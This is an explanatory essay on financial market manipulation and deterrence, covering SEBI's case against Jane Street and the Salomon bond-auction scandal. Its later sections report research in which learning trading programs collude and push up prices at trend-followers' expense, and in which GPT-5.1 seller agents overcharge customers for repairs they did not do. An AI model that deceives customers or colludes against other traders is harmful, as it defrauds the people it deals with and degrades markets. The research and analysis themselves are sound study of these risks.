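The prices in SEBI's order confirm this. A trader who buys a call and sells a put with the same strike price has in effect agreed to buy the index at that price. The index level that option traders are paying is therefore the strike price plus the cost of the call, minus the cost of the put. The table shows this level for options with a strike price of 47,000.

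| End of minute | Index calculated from shares | Index implied by options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 46,814 | 47,335 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 46,879 | 47,180 | 300 |
| 9:17 | 47,015 | 47,109 | 95 |
| 9:20 | 47,144 | 47,237 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,177 | 47,187 | 10 |

For those eight minutes, buying bank shares and selling the index through options was a standard arbitrage. Anyone who did it would have pushed share prices up until the gap closed. Selling the shares later the same day can also be part of the trade, because an arbitrageur whose options expire at the close no longer needs the shares to offset them.

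But arbitrage doesn't explain the size of the option position. An arbitrageur buys about as much in one market as it sells in the other, so it profits whichever way prices go. In the first eight minutes, Jane Street bought $67 million of the six largest banks' shares and futures, while taking an option position that would profit from a fall, with about $1 billion of exposure. It built nearly three-quarters of the morning's option position after 9:22, when the price gap had almost closed, though the gap may have reopened later.

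In August 2024 the firm told SEBI that its trades served to "remove unwanted delta", meaning exposure to movements in the index. The morning purchases offset part of its bet that the index would fall. The afternoon sales had the opposite effect, and its options' exposure to a fall kept growing until almost 2 p.m.

A source told Risk.net that Jane Street was running parallel strategies. It may have run an arbitrage alongside a separate bet that bank shares would fall, which would have been reasonable after HDFC Bank's disappointing results the evening before. If separate programs made the two sets of trades, their combined record could look like a single scheme. SEBI inferred a scheme from the trades' size, aggressiveness and quick reversal, and it applied a standard of "preponderance of probability", or more likely than not.

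### Did the trades move the index?

Jane Street also argues that bank shares rose and fell regardless of its trading. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm's lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the tribunal on October 5 that the shares had risen while Jane Street was selling.

SEBI's figures for July 10, 2024 give this argument some support. SEBI describes a sharp fall in the index towards the end of that day. But eight of the 11 bank futures that Jane Street sold in the last hour were trading higher when it stopped selling than when it began, and so were futures on the index. SEBI could reply that prices would have risen further without the sales.

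SEBI's main measure of price impact can't settle this. SEBI took the difference between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade immediately before it, then added up the differences. On the morning of January 17, the firm's purchases of ICICI Bank shares had a total of plus 1,653 rupees, while everyone else's trades had a total of minus 1,659. The share price fell from 994 rupees to 988. A buyer who keeps paying slightly more than the last price will build up a large total even if the price drops back each time. Applied to the whole index, the measure attributes a rise of 49,000 points to Jane Street's share purchases, which would have more than doubled the index.

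The measure does show that Jane Street was buying urgently. The firm was also by far the largest net buyer and accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in most of the bank shares, so its orders very probably had some effect on prices. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how large that effect was.

### Before the tribunal

The Securities Appellate Tribunal heard an appeal in September and October 2026 over which documents SEBI must hand over, not whether Jane Street manipulated the market. On September 4 the firm argued that two earlier surveillance reports had found no evidence of manipulation. The National Stock Exchange prepared one in November 2024, and SEBI's own surveillance department prepared the other a month later, according to Kochuveedan (2026) in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*. Both reports covered January 2023 to April 2024,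 which includes SEBI's main example, January 17.

Khambata asked for the correspondence between SEBI and the exchange, and for the complaint that he said had led SEBI to set up a new investigating team in December 2024. Jane Street also asked for full order logs, including the names of its counterparties.

SEBI replied on October 6 that it had already provided more than 10 gigabytes of data and that Jane Street should explain its trades. According to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026), SEBI's counsel said the order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could show that it had not manipulated the market. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI accused the firm of stalling by asking for draft documents and transcripts of officials' calls. More than a year after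 the interim order, the firm had not filed a reply to it.

SEBI had removed the counterparties' names from the data it shared. It argued that the names were irrelevant because it did not accuse Jane Street of colluding with the counterparties.

Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal finished hearing arguments on October 21 and reserved its decision. No news of a ruling had appeared by early December. A ruling would still not settle the main question, because SEBI is still investigating and has not issued the formal notice that comes before a final decision.

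The earlier surveillance reports, which found no manipulation, help Jane Street's case because they covered many of the same trades. But the exchange soon changed its position. In February 2025, acting on SEBI's instructions, it wrote to Jane Street that the firm's trading appeared to be "fraudulent and manipulative".

### The February warning

That letter told Jane Street to avoid large open positions and the trading pattern the exchange objected to, and to report to the exchange daily. Jane Street replied twice that month and, SEBI says, made commitments to the exchange.

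SEBI alleges that Jane Street was pushing closing prices again by May 2025. On May 15, the firm bought about $580 million of share futures and $295 million of Nifty futures in the last two hours of trading, while holding options that would gain from a rise. It accounted for a quarter of trading in those Nifty futures while it was buying them. The signs of aggressive buying are weaker than for January 2024. In Axis Bank and Bharti Airtel, for example, Jane Street's purchases lowered the price slightly, by SEBI's own measure.

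A trader that repeats an offence after such a warning can hardly expect to go unnoticed, so if SEBI is right, Jane Street must have expected a light penalty or misjudged how seriously the regulator took the matter. If Jane Street is right, it continued a business that it believed was legal.

### What access to India was worth

Fortune (2025) puts Jane Street's trading gains in India at $4.3 billion in little more than two years, or about $160 million a month. The alleged unlawful gain was less than four months of such gains. With G = 570 and L = 160 in the formula for when cheating pays, certain exclusion from the market would deter any trader whose monthly δ was above 0.78. Even a 6% chance of losing five years of access would have cost more on average than the alleged gain, ignoring interest.

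These figures assume Jane Street would have kept earning at the same rate. It might not have, because in October 2024 SEBI had announced tighter rules for expiry-day options.

The profitability of the firm's business is only weak evidence of its innocence. Its defenders could argue that nobody would risk so profitable a business for a relatively small extra gain, but JPMorgan's traders also had a valuable business to protect, and they spoofed for eight years. If SEBI eventually proves its case, then a stake in the market worth billions of dollars did not restrain one of its largest traders.

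SEBI lifted the trading ban in July 2025, after Jane Street put the $570 million in escrow. According to SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025), a separate direction to the firm to refrain from fraudulent trading stayed in force after the ban ended. Deccan Chronicle reports that Jane Street had still not resumed trading in India by October 2026. At its former rate, the firm would have brought in about $2.4 billion over those fifteen months, more than four times the deposit. It may have stayed away because it could not tell which trades SEBI would object to next.

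The ban did not apply to Jane Street's business in other countries, so even permanent exclusion from India would have left its minmax payoff well above zero. Jane Street also trades its own money, so it has few clients who could leave because of an accusation.

### What the small traders could see

Most of the option traders had no way of knowing what Jane Street was doing. Only 4,675 people and firms traded all three of the largest bank shares on January 17, compared with 1.6 million who traded the options. Those who traded only options generally took the index as given. HDFC Bank's results were an obvious explanation for the day's swings, so a small trader who lost money had little reason to suspect manipulation. Jane Street apparently did not know who its counterparties were, since it was still asking the tribunal for their names in 2026.

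SEBI says its inquiry began with press reports about a lawsuit. Jane Street had sued Millennium Management, an investment firm, to protect its future profits from a rival, accusing it of using Jane Street's secret trading strategy. In April 2024 the press reported that the strategy involved Indian options, and SEBI started to examine Jane Street's trades.

Small traders could have stopped buying options at any time, and many had good reason to. SEBI had already published research on their losses, and Informist says the regulator saw that research differently after examining Jane Street. But options close to expiry attract people who want a large bet for little money. In SEBI's example, options that cost about 1 rupee give the same exposure as a share that costs 100 rupees. As long as new traders replaced those who gave up, Jane Street would have lost little from the departures, just as a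 dealer with a waiting list loses little when a client leaves.

### Smaller firms, similar accusations

In August and September 2026, SEBI took interim action against much smaller traders over similar conduct. The first case involved two entities' trades on August 13 in the closing auction for the Sensex, another Indian share index. Business Today's *SEBI flags prima facie manipulation in Sensex closing auction session* (2026) reports that SEBI linked their aggressive orders to Sensex options that expired that day. SEBI acted within a week.

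The second case involved a broker, Prrsaar Sampada, and a related company, Chaubara Eats. SEBI alleges that between December 2025 and June 2026 they traded futures on individual stocks to move prices, and profited from options on the same stocks. SEBI froze 281 million rupees, less than 1% of the sum in the Jane Street case. According to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026), the companies chose relatively small stocks, whose prices were easier to move by trading.

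If these allegations are true, a trader can profit in this way without dominating a whole market. It needs only enough money to move the price of one thinly traded asset, and a larger position whose value depends on that price. A small firm also has a smaller stake in the market to protect.

The trades in the second case allegedly began five months after the Jane Street order, so the order evidently did not deter everyone, though it may have deterred others. So far, SEBI has required Jane Street to deposit only the alleged gain, which does little to deter anyone who sees a fair chance of escaping detection.

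Prrsaar stopped trading its own money after the exchange questioned it in February and March 2026. SEBI and the exchange later found a similar pattern in Chaubara's trades. If SEBI is right about both companies, the exchange's questions stopped the trading under Prrsaar's name but not under Chaubara's. Counterparties would have struggled to connect the two companies. SEBI could find out who was behind them, as it had with Jane Street's four trading companies, which it first linked through the janestreet.com domain on their account applications.

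## What traders lose after misconduct is exposed

Jane Street has no publicly traded shares, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much SEBI's accusations reduced the value of its future business. For a publicly traded firm, economists can estimate this loss from the share price, which reflects the profits investors expect. They take the sudden fall in the firm's total market value on news of misconduct, subtract fines and compensation, and call the remainder the reputational loss. It corresponds roughly to R × δ/(1 − δ) in the formula for when cheating is profitable, so they don't have to measure R or δ separately.

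### Reading the loss from share prices

To estimate the reputational loss, researchers first remove the effect of the wider market from the fall in the firm's share price. Suppose a share that normally moves in line with the market falls 3% on the day the misconduct is exposed, while the market falls 1%. The abnormal fall is 2%. If the firm was worth £10 billion, the news cost its shareholders £200 million. Subtracting £30 million for a fine and compensation leaves a reputational loss of £170 million.

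The estimate is too low if the news leaked, because the share price will have fallen before the official announcement. It is too high if investors expect further fines or lawsuits, since the price then falls by the cost of those as well. The price also falls when a firm has to give up a profitable but illegal business, even if every client stays. When the offender is one trading desk in a huge bank, the business it loses may be too small to show in the share price.

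### Wrongs to customers and wrongs to strangers

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoided several of these problems by studying British cases from 2001 to early 2011. In those years the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only once, after finishing the investigation and setting the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. The researchers found 83 announcements about listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped those where news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear, or other events could have moved the share price, which left 40 cases, 29 of them at financial companies.

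The table shows the average results as percentages of each firm's market value, over the three days around the announcement.

| Who was harmed | Abnormal change in share price | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Third parties (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | None (a gain of 0.43%) |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |

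Across all cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine, or five times the fine and compensation together. But it came entirely from firms that had harmed their own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. When the victims were people who did not deal with the firm, its share price rose slightly, but the rise could easily be chance.

Armour and colleagues expected this difference because clients have reason to leave or demand better terms when they learn that a firm cheated its clients, but may expect the same good service as before if it only cheated strangers.

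Manipulation on an anonymous exchange usually harms third parties. Anonymity protects a spoofer only until a regulator publishes its name, but these results suggest that its clients may stay even then. Some of JPMorgan's clients had benefited from its spoofing.

Suppose a firm worth £10 billion thinks it has a one-in-four chance of being exposed. At the average losses in the table, it would expect to lose about £66 million by cheating customers and about £5 million by cheating third parties. To deter both equally, the authorities would have to make the fine for harming third parties nearly 14 times as large. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers argue that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties. They note that later fines for rigging interest-rate benchmarks and currency markets were much larger than those in their sample.

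There is little evidence on manipulation itself. Most of the 14 third-party cases involved failures to report transactions or to guard against money laundering. Two concerned market misconduct, and the regulator found that the firm had moved a price in only one of them, Deutsche Bank's trading in shares of the truckmaker Scania. With so few cases, the margin of error is also wide enough that a reputational loss of 1% or more could go undetected.

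Harm to customers can also be hard to separate from harm to third parties. In 2004 the regulator fined Morgan Grenfell, a Deutsche Bank subsidiary, for buying shares before it carried out a client's large order, which made the client pay more. Armour and colleagues count this as harm to a customer, but strangers who bought the same shares that day may have overpaid too. Many of the people a dominant dealer harmed on an exchange would also be its clients elsewhere, but a dominant trader that only traded its own money on exchanges would have no clients to lose.

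The reputational loss was also a smaller share of market value at larger firms. The researchers estimate that doubling a firm's size reduces the loss by about 0.3 percentage points. They suggest that investors already know more about large firms, so an announcement surprises them less. Clients may also find a large firm harder to replace. But the result is statistically weak and disappears in some of the paper's checks.

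Accounting fraud causes a large reputational loss, as expected of misconduct that harms investors. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 firms that the SEC pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. According to a University of Washington summary, for every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 in expected legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

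Reputational losses are harder to measure in American cases because news of an investigation, a verdict and lawsuits can emerge over several years. Armour and colleagues also cite a 2017 study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that found smaller losses, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

### Salomon's false bids

In 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers was probably the most powerful firm in the $2.2 trillion market for US government debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Punishes Salomon, Rescinds Harsh Penalty*. It was a primary dealer, one of about 40 firms that traded directly with the Federal Reserve.

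The US Treasury sells its debt at auctions, where bidders state the interest rate they will accept. It fills the lowest-rate bids first. If bids at the highest accepted rate exceed the amount left to sell, each of those bidders gets the same percentage of what it asked for, so a larger bid wins more. To stop one firm from dominating an auction, the Treasury let nobody buy more than 35% of an issue. In July 1990, after Salomon had bid for more than an entire issue of bonds from a government agency, the Treasury also stopped counting bids above 35% at any one rate.

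Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government trading desk, got around the limit by bidding in customers' names without their permission. The table combines figures from the *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve Board, 1992) and *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund, Thomas W. Strauss* (SEC, 1992).

| Auction | Salomon's own bid | False bids in customers' names | Total as a share of the issue |
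|---|---|---|---|
| December 27, 1990 | $2.975 billion | $1 billion | 47% |
| February 21, 1991 | $3.15 billion | $6.3 billion | 105% |
| April 25, 1991 | $3 billion | $1 billion | 44% |
| May 22, 1991 | $4.2 billion | $0.5 billion | 42%, including notes it had already agreed to buy and did not report |

In February Salomon ended up with 57% of the notes. Mozer had a clerk record sales of the extra notes to the two customers and back to Salomon, and told the clerk not to send the customers the usual confirmations. Salomon blamed another false bid that month, for $1 billion, on a practical joke gone wrong.

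The scheme began to come to light by chance, because a dealer related to one of those customers, Mercury Asset Management, had bid in the same February auction. In April the Treasury wrote to Mercury to say that it would treat the two firms as one bidder in future, and sent Mozer a copy. Mozer told Mercury that a clerk had made a mistake. On April 24 he told his boss, John Meriwether, about the false Mercury bid but not the others. Meriwether warned him that it threatened his career, but Mozer submitted another false bid the next day.

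By the end of April, Meriwether, the chairman John Gutfreund, the president Thomas Strauss and the firm's chief lawyer had agreed to report the bid to the government. None of them did so for more than three months, and none restricted Mozer's trading. Each later said he had expected the others to deal with Mozer or had been waiting for instructions.

### The squeeze

The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Salomon and a handful of customers bought $10.6 billion of the $11.3 billion in notes open to competitive bids in the May auction. Most of the customers' bids were genuine. Other dealers had sold these notes before the auction and then had to buy or borrow them from the few firms that had any.

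Salomon profited from the shortage. Banks often borrow against securities through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they sell the securities and promise to buy them back soon. Lenders wanted the scarce notes so badly that they accepted interest rates 1 to 2 percentage points below normal. On $5 billion of notes, that would save a borrower about $140,000 to $280,000 a day.

Other traders noticed the shortage and complained. The Treasury alerted the SEC a week after the auction, and the investigations that followed led Salomon to hire a law firm to look into its conduct. Salomon admitted some of the false bids on August 9 and revealed on August 14 that its top executives had known about one of them since April. The Department of Justice later alleged that Salomon and other firms had also conspired in June and July to keep the notes scarce.

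### The run on Salomon

Salomon's share price fell from more than $36 on August 9 to less than $27 on August 15. In *The Salomon Brothers Treasury Auction Scandal*, Macfarlane, who was the firm's treasurer, recalls that many clients stopped dealing with it. The California state pension fund CalPERS, the bond investor PIMCO and the World Bank did so publicly, and the British Treasury dropped Salomon from a sale of British Telecom shares.

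Salomon's lenders were a greater danger. Loomis (1997), in *Warren Buffett's wild ride at Salomon*, reports that the firm had $150 billion in assets and only $4 billion of shareholders' money. Most of the rest was debt due within six months. Noteholders rushed to sell their notes back to Salomon, which stopped buying after about $700 million. Even repo lenders, who held securities as protection, became reluctant to lend or demanded better terms. By September 30 Salomon had cut its assets to $97 billion.

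A run by lenders is less likely to collapse than a boycott, because each lender that leaves a heavily indebted firm makes the others more likely to lose their money and so gives them a reason to leave quickly. The punishment grows as more lenders join, and nobody has to organise it. A dominant trader is exposed to such a run if it relies on short-term loans, but not if it trades with its own money.

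Long relationships helped Salomon survive. Macfarlane found that most of the clients who stayed had dealt with the firm for years and knew its staff well. By January 1992 most repo lenders had returned on normal terms. Repeated dealing gives a trader more to lose, but it can also make clients more forgiving once they learn of misconduct.

### Customers, lenders and the government

On August 18 the Treasury barred Salomon from its auctions. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway had invested $700 million in the firm, was taking over as chairman that day. He believed the ban would bankrupt Salomon and telephoned the Treasury secretary, who agreed within hours to let the firm bid for itself but not for customers. Customer bids were only a small part of Salomon's auction business. Macfarlane had told the board that the firm might survive a ban from the auctions, but that losing its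 status as a primary dealer would be "fatal".

Salomon kept its status as a primary dealer. In May 1992 it agreed to pay $290 million, including $100 million to compensate victims, and the government brought no criminal charges against it. The SEC chairman called the fine "pretty absorbable". According to American Banker's *Solomon accepts $290 million fine, 60-day suspension as primary dealer*, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stopped trading with the firm for about two months that summer, and the Treasury let it bid for customers again in August.

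The fall in Salomon's share price gives a rough idea of the total damage. Berkshire's $700 million investment was convertible into 12% of the company at $38 a share, which implies about 135 million other shares. Those shares fell by $9 each, a loss of about $1.2 billion, or four times the settlement. Under the usual method, the remaining $900 million or so would count as reputational loss.

But lost customers cannot account for the whole fall in Salomon's value. In mid-August investors did not know whether the government would prosecute Salomon or end its business with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, and some of the fall reflected those fears. Clients and lenders shared them, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the loss was punishment by customers and how much was punishment by the government.

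The government was also Salomon's counterparty. The Treasury is the only seller of new Treasury debt, and no other client could replace the Federal Reserve. Salomon could have survived losing most of its other counterparties one at a time, but not these two. The president of the New York Fed called the cost to the government of Salomon's bids "very, very small", so the threat to cut the firm off was far out of proportion to the direct harm. The New York Fed carried out a milder version of this threat in 1993, when it stopped trading with another dealer, Daiwa, for a month. McDonough (1993) explained in *Daiwa Securities America Inc* that Daiwa had submitted one of Salomon's bids under its own name in 1989.

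An AI trader that dominated a stock exchange might have no counterparty of this kind. The nearest equivalents would be its lenders, its clearing house and the exchange.

### Who bore the loss

Smith (2020), in *Economics and Ethics*, cites the Salomon scandal as evidence that market forces strongly deter misconduct, because the scandal greatly reduced the value of the firm's business and its prospects as an independent company. He also argues that badly designed rules encourage people to cheat. Salomon remained independent for six more years, until Travelers agreed to buy it for $9 billion in 1997.

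The opposing view is that a loss of this size deters misconduct only if the people deciding whether to cheat expect to bear it. Suppose a manipulation would earn a firm $20 million, with a 5% chance of exposure that would cost the firm $1.2 billion. The expected cost is $60 million, so the firm should refuse. But a trader who would receive 5% of the gain as a bonus, and lose a job worth $10 million if caught, stands to gain $1 million against an expected loss of $500,000. Whenever the chance of exposure is between 1.7% and 10%, the trader expects to profit from a manipulation that the firm should refuse.

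Bonuses may not fully explain Mozer's conduct. He told Meriwether that Salomon's trading desks needed the notes, and Loomis describes him as at war with the Treasury over its bidding rules. The executives had more to lose than he did but kept quiet. Reporting him would have brought trouble at once, while silence might have avoided it. They all lost their jobs in August. American Banker's *Gutfreund agrees to pay $100,000 SEC* reports that Gutfreund was also banned for life from heading a brokerage or investment company. Buffett, who sat on Salomon's board, had a great deal at stake as well, but nobody told him about the false bids until August 8.

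Both views can be right, because Salomon's losses were large but the prospect of them did not deter Mozer. The British and American estimates, like court records, cannot show how many traders refrain from misconduct.

### A trader with no career

An AI trader has no bonus or job, so whether it takes the firm's losses into account depends on the goals its operator gives it. If the operator subtracts the full expected cost of exposure from its reward, including lost clients and more expensive loans, the program would weigh the $60 million expected cost against the $20 million gain and have a stronger reason than Mozer to protect Salomon's future. If the operator rewards it only for trading profit, it would have less reason than he did, because it does not risk dismissal or prison.

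The people who choose the program's goals still have bonuses and careers. A manager whose pay depends on this year's profit may set goals that ignore a loss that might come in five years, or may not ask why the program is doing so well. The firm's interests would then still differ from an employee's, but that employee would be the manager instead of the trader.

The firm would also find it harder to show that it had changed after a scandal. The Treasury softened its ban partly because Salomon's top executives had resigned, which was a serious loss for them. A firm loses very little by deleting a trading program if it can train another. Regulators and clients would have better reason to trust the firm again if it had replaced the managers who set the program's goals, or changed how it paid them.

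## Whether AI traders learn restraint

A firm that trains a trading program decides which profits count and how much weight later profits get. In a reinforcement-learning program, that weight is a number a programmer sets, often for technical reasons unrelated to customers. Future dealings can restrain the program only if the number is high enough and the program loses business by cheating while it is learning.

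### How training sets the weight of the future

Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, keeps a table of estimates. Each estimate is the total profit to expect from taking a particular action in a particular situation. After every trade, the program updates the estimate for what it has just done:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

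The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the discount factor. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes one more setting, which controls how often the program experiments instead of taking the action with the highest estimate. Programmers generally reduce the experimenting as the estimates improve.

The program applies δ at every step, so the length of a step matters a great deal. Suppose δ is 0.99 and cheating today will cost a firm $1 million in lost business a month from now.

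| Length of a step | Steps in a month of trading | What the loss counts for today |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 21 | $810,000 |
| One hour | about 137 | about $250,000 |
| Five minutes | 1,638 | 7 cents |

A firm that discounts at 8% a year would value the same loss at $994,000. A program that acts every five minutes would need a δ of about 0.999996 to match the firm. Programmers often choose much lower values, because programs tend to learn faster and more reliably when distant profits count for less. By the earlier arithmetic, a fast trader seems easier to deter than a slow one, but only if its program discounts at the firm's yearly rate.

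Programs also usually train in episodes, and the simulated market resets after each one. A loss that comes after an episode ends doesn't affect what the program learns, even with a δ of 1. If each episode is one trading day and customers take a week to leave, the program never loses them in training. Longer episodes help, but each one still has a known last round.

Finally, the simulated market has to punish cheating. If its customers never leave, and the owner does not subtract lost business from the reward, even a very patient program will learn that cheating does not reduce its later rewards.

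### Traders that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) put Q-learning programs in a market where they could punish one another. Two or more of these programs had private information about what an asset was worth. They traded alongside noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a long-term investor who responded only to the price. A market maker set prices by learning from past orders. The programs could not communicate, and they could observe one another's trading only through its effect on the previous period's price.

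Informed traders earn more if they all hold back, because each one's purchases raise the price for the others. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent.

| What the traders do | Profit of each | Share of the news that reaches the price |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise today's profit (33.3 shares each) | $11.11 | 67% |
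| Both hold back (25 shares each) | $12.50 | 50% |
| One holds back and the other buys 37.5 shares | $9.38 and $14.06 | 62.5% |

The first row is the competitive benchmark and the second is what a perfect cartel would earn. A trader who breaks away from the cartel gains $1.56 once, then loses $1.39 in every later period if the other stops holding back. By the formula for when cheating pays, holding back is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.53, or at least 0.75 with ten traders. In Dou and colleagues' model, patience and a small number of traders also make collusion easier.

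In the experiments, the programs' profits showed collusion when market noise was low or high, but not when it was moderate. Goldstein attributes the low-noise and high-noise cases to different mechanisms.

When there was little noise, the programs learned to punish unusually large orders. Such an order pushed the price past a threshold, and the other programs then traded more aggressively, which hurt the program that had placed it. The programs gave up immediate profit to avoid this punishment. According to Dou and colleagues, the punishment works only if prices reveal what others are doing, but it cannot sustain collusion where prices already reflect nearly all the available information.

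When there was a lot of noise, the programs held back because of a learning error. Suppose aggressive trades earn 12 on average and cautious ones 10, and a program has estimated both correctly. An aggressive trade then loses 30 through bad luck. With w at 0.1, and leaving later profits aside, the estimate for aggressive trading falls to 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 30 = 7.8. Cautious trading now looks better, and a program that has nearly stopped experimenting may never correct its estimate. Profits on large orders vary more, so bad luck is more likely to make a program stop placing them.

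This second kind of caution is unrelated to future dealings, and it depends on every trader using a similarly flawed program. A dominant trader with a better program could place the large orders that the others had given up.

The first mechanism is evidence that a trading program can respond to the threat of future punishment, as the first view requires. But the threat comes from fellow traders, who punish competition. In the example, the people on the other side of the trades lose $25.00 when the traders hold back and $22.22 when they don't. Prices also reflect less of the news when the traders hold back, and Goldstein reports lower liquidity and less informative prices under both mechanisms. The folk theorem allows for arrangements like this one, which harm everybody else.

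A dominant trader wouldn't need the arrangement. If it alone had the information, it would buy 50 shares and earn the cartel's entire $25 without having to watch a rival or be patient.

### Pushing prices up together

In a second project, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the programs some ability to plan. The simpler programs only reacted to past results, while the new ones could also anticipate how the market would develop. The market included trend-followers, who buy because a price has been rising. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents the research as showing how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors.

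In a typical sequence Goldstein describes, the asset's true value rises, and the programs buy until the price has risen by more than the news justifies. Trend-followers join in. The programs then unwind their positions as the price returns to the true value, profiting at the trend-followers' expense. Programs that could not plan did not do this.

Each program might gain by selling before the others. Goldstein says the mechanism that prevents this resembles the price-triggered punishments but is more complex. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, competition between predators protected the victim, so programs that learn to cooperate could remove that protection.

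Trend-followers who learned from their losses might stop following trends, and the profit would then disappear. But real investors have kept chasing rising prices for a very long time.

Regulators usually want evidence of communication or intent before they act against collusion. These programs did not communicate, and proving intent would be as hard as in a spoofing case.

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) shows that programs can push prices up without any threat of punishment. The model has one market maker, which decides how far each trade moves the price, and one market taker, which decides how much to trade. Each tries to increase the value of its own cash and shares at the current price.

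Suppose the maker owns 60 shares and the taker owns 40, and the price is $100. The taker buys one share from the maker, and the maker lets this raise the price to $101. In the model, the trade takes place at the new price, so the taker pays $101 for a share worth $101 and gains $40 on its original 40 shares. The maker gains $60. Neither can buy forever, so the price keeps drifting upward only if purchases raise it by more in total than sales lower it.

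Foscari and colleagues prove that a broad class of simple learning methods reaches overpricing in finite time and stays there. This happens whether the programs consider only the next period or the distant future, so raising δ would not prevent it. The overpricing cannot last if the two programs hold no shares between them, because they then have no common interest in a higher price.

The gains in this model exist only on paper, because the total amounts of cash and shares never change and no outsider can buy at the inflated price. In a real market, newcomers would overpay, and companies that took the price as information could make bad investments. The model also gives reason to doubt that a large holding encourages good behaviour, since its owner may just want a high price, as the Hunts did with silver.

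### A program that trades alone

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a program to find profitable round trips, with no other trader for it to collude with. The program had 21 steps to complete each round trip, and nothing after the last step counted towards its results. Its discount factor (δ) was 0.99, so a profit at the last step counted 82% as much as one at the first.

They compared the program with a method that knew the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate the numbers in it from sample orders. The table gives the average profit of each, in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money.

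| Volatility per step | Learning program, 500 training episodes | Formula, 500 sample orders | Formula, 5,000 sample orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 (could easily be luck) | −5,942 | −4,082 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |

At the two lower levels of volatility, the program's profit was small but too consistent to attribute to chance. At the middle level, the program did better than the formula, even when the formula had ten times as much data. At the lowest level, the formula did better once it had 5,000 orders to learn from. At the highest level, which was based on Microsoft's shares, neither method made a reliable profit.

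The simulated market was also unusually easy to manipulate. Making an order ten times as large increased its permanent effect on the price by only about 26%. Under a square-root rule, the effect would have more than tripled.

The program learned to buy for 20 steps and then sell everything at once, but the way its reward was defined may have produced much of this strategy. The reward formula that Tsaknaki and colleagues print adds the value of shares bought instead of subtracting it, so buying increases the immediate reward. When they reversed the sign, the program sold first. Buying first and selling first can both be profitable in this market, and the final trade was forced because the program had to end with no holding. The experiment therefore shows that a program can end up with a manipulative strategy, but it is weaker evidence that the program found the strategy by seeking profit.

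The simulated trader could not have learned restraint, because its market had no customers who could leave and reset after every episode. Tsaknaki and colleagues leave markets with several strategic traders to future work. Shearer and Rauterberg's benchmark manipulator gave up some trading profit, but not out of restraint.

### Language models as buyers and sellers

The weight a language-model agent gives to later rounds depends on how its developer trained it and on its instructions. The agent has no discount factor δ that its owner can look up or adjust, so researchers can only infer this weight from its behavior.

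In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a market for credence goods, which are services whose buyers can't easily tell what they needed or what they got. Car repair is one example, and a securities dealer's clients have a similar problem.

Each market had four sellers and four customers. A customer's problem was equally likely to be big or small. A major repair cost the seller $6 and fixed either kind, while a minor one cost $2 and fixed only a small problem. A customer gained $10 if the repair worked and nothing if it didn't, but paid either way. Staying out of the market was worth $1.60. Sellers could do the minor repair and charge for the major one.

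When the agents met only once, sellers with selfish instructions or none always planned to cheat in this way, and no customers came to them. Over 16 rounds, the cheating continued, but sellers cut their prices, and nearly all the customers were buying by the fourth round. A customer who always gets the minor repair gains $5 on average before paying, so buying is worthwhile only at a price of $3 or less. But the selfish sellers' prices for the major repair settled at about $4 to $6.

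In half of the markets, customers could recognise each seller from one round to the next, but knew only their own experience with it. The table shows average total income over the 16 rounds. The four customers together would have earned $102 by staying out.

| Sellers' instructions | Customers could recognise sellers | Customers' income | Sellers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise their own payoff | No | $160 | $84 |
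| Maximise their own payoff | Yes | $55 | $100 |
| None | No | $103 | $131 |
| None | Yes | $184 | $138 |

Being able to recognise sellers helped customers when the sellers had no instructions about what to aim for, and those sellers also cheated slightly less. But recognition reduced customers' income by about two-thirds when the sellers were told to maximise their own payoff. Erlei and Meub found that customers paid attention to prices and not to the sellers' incentives. Once prices were low enough, customers kept going back to sellers who had cheated them.

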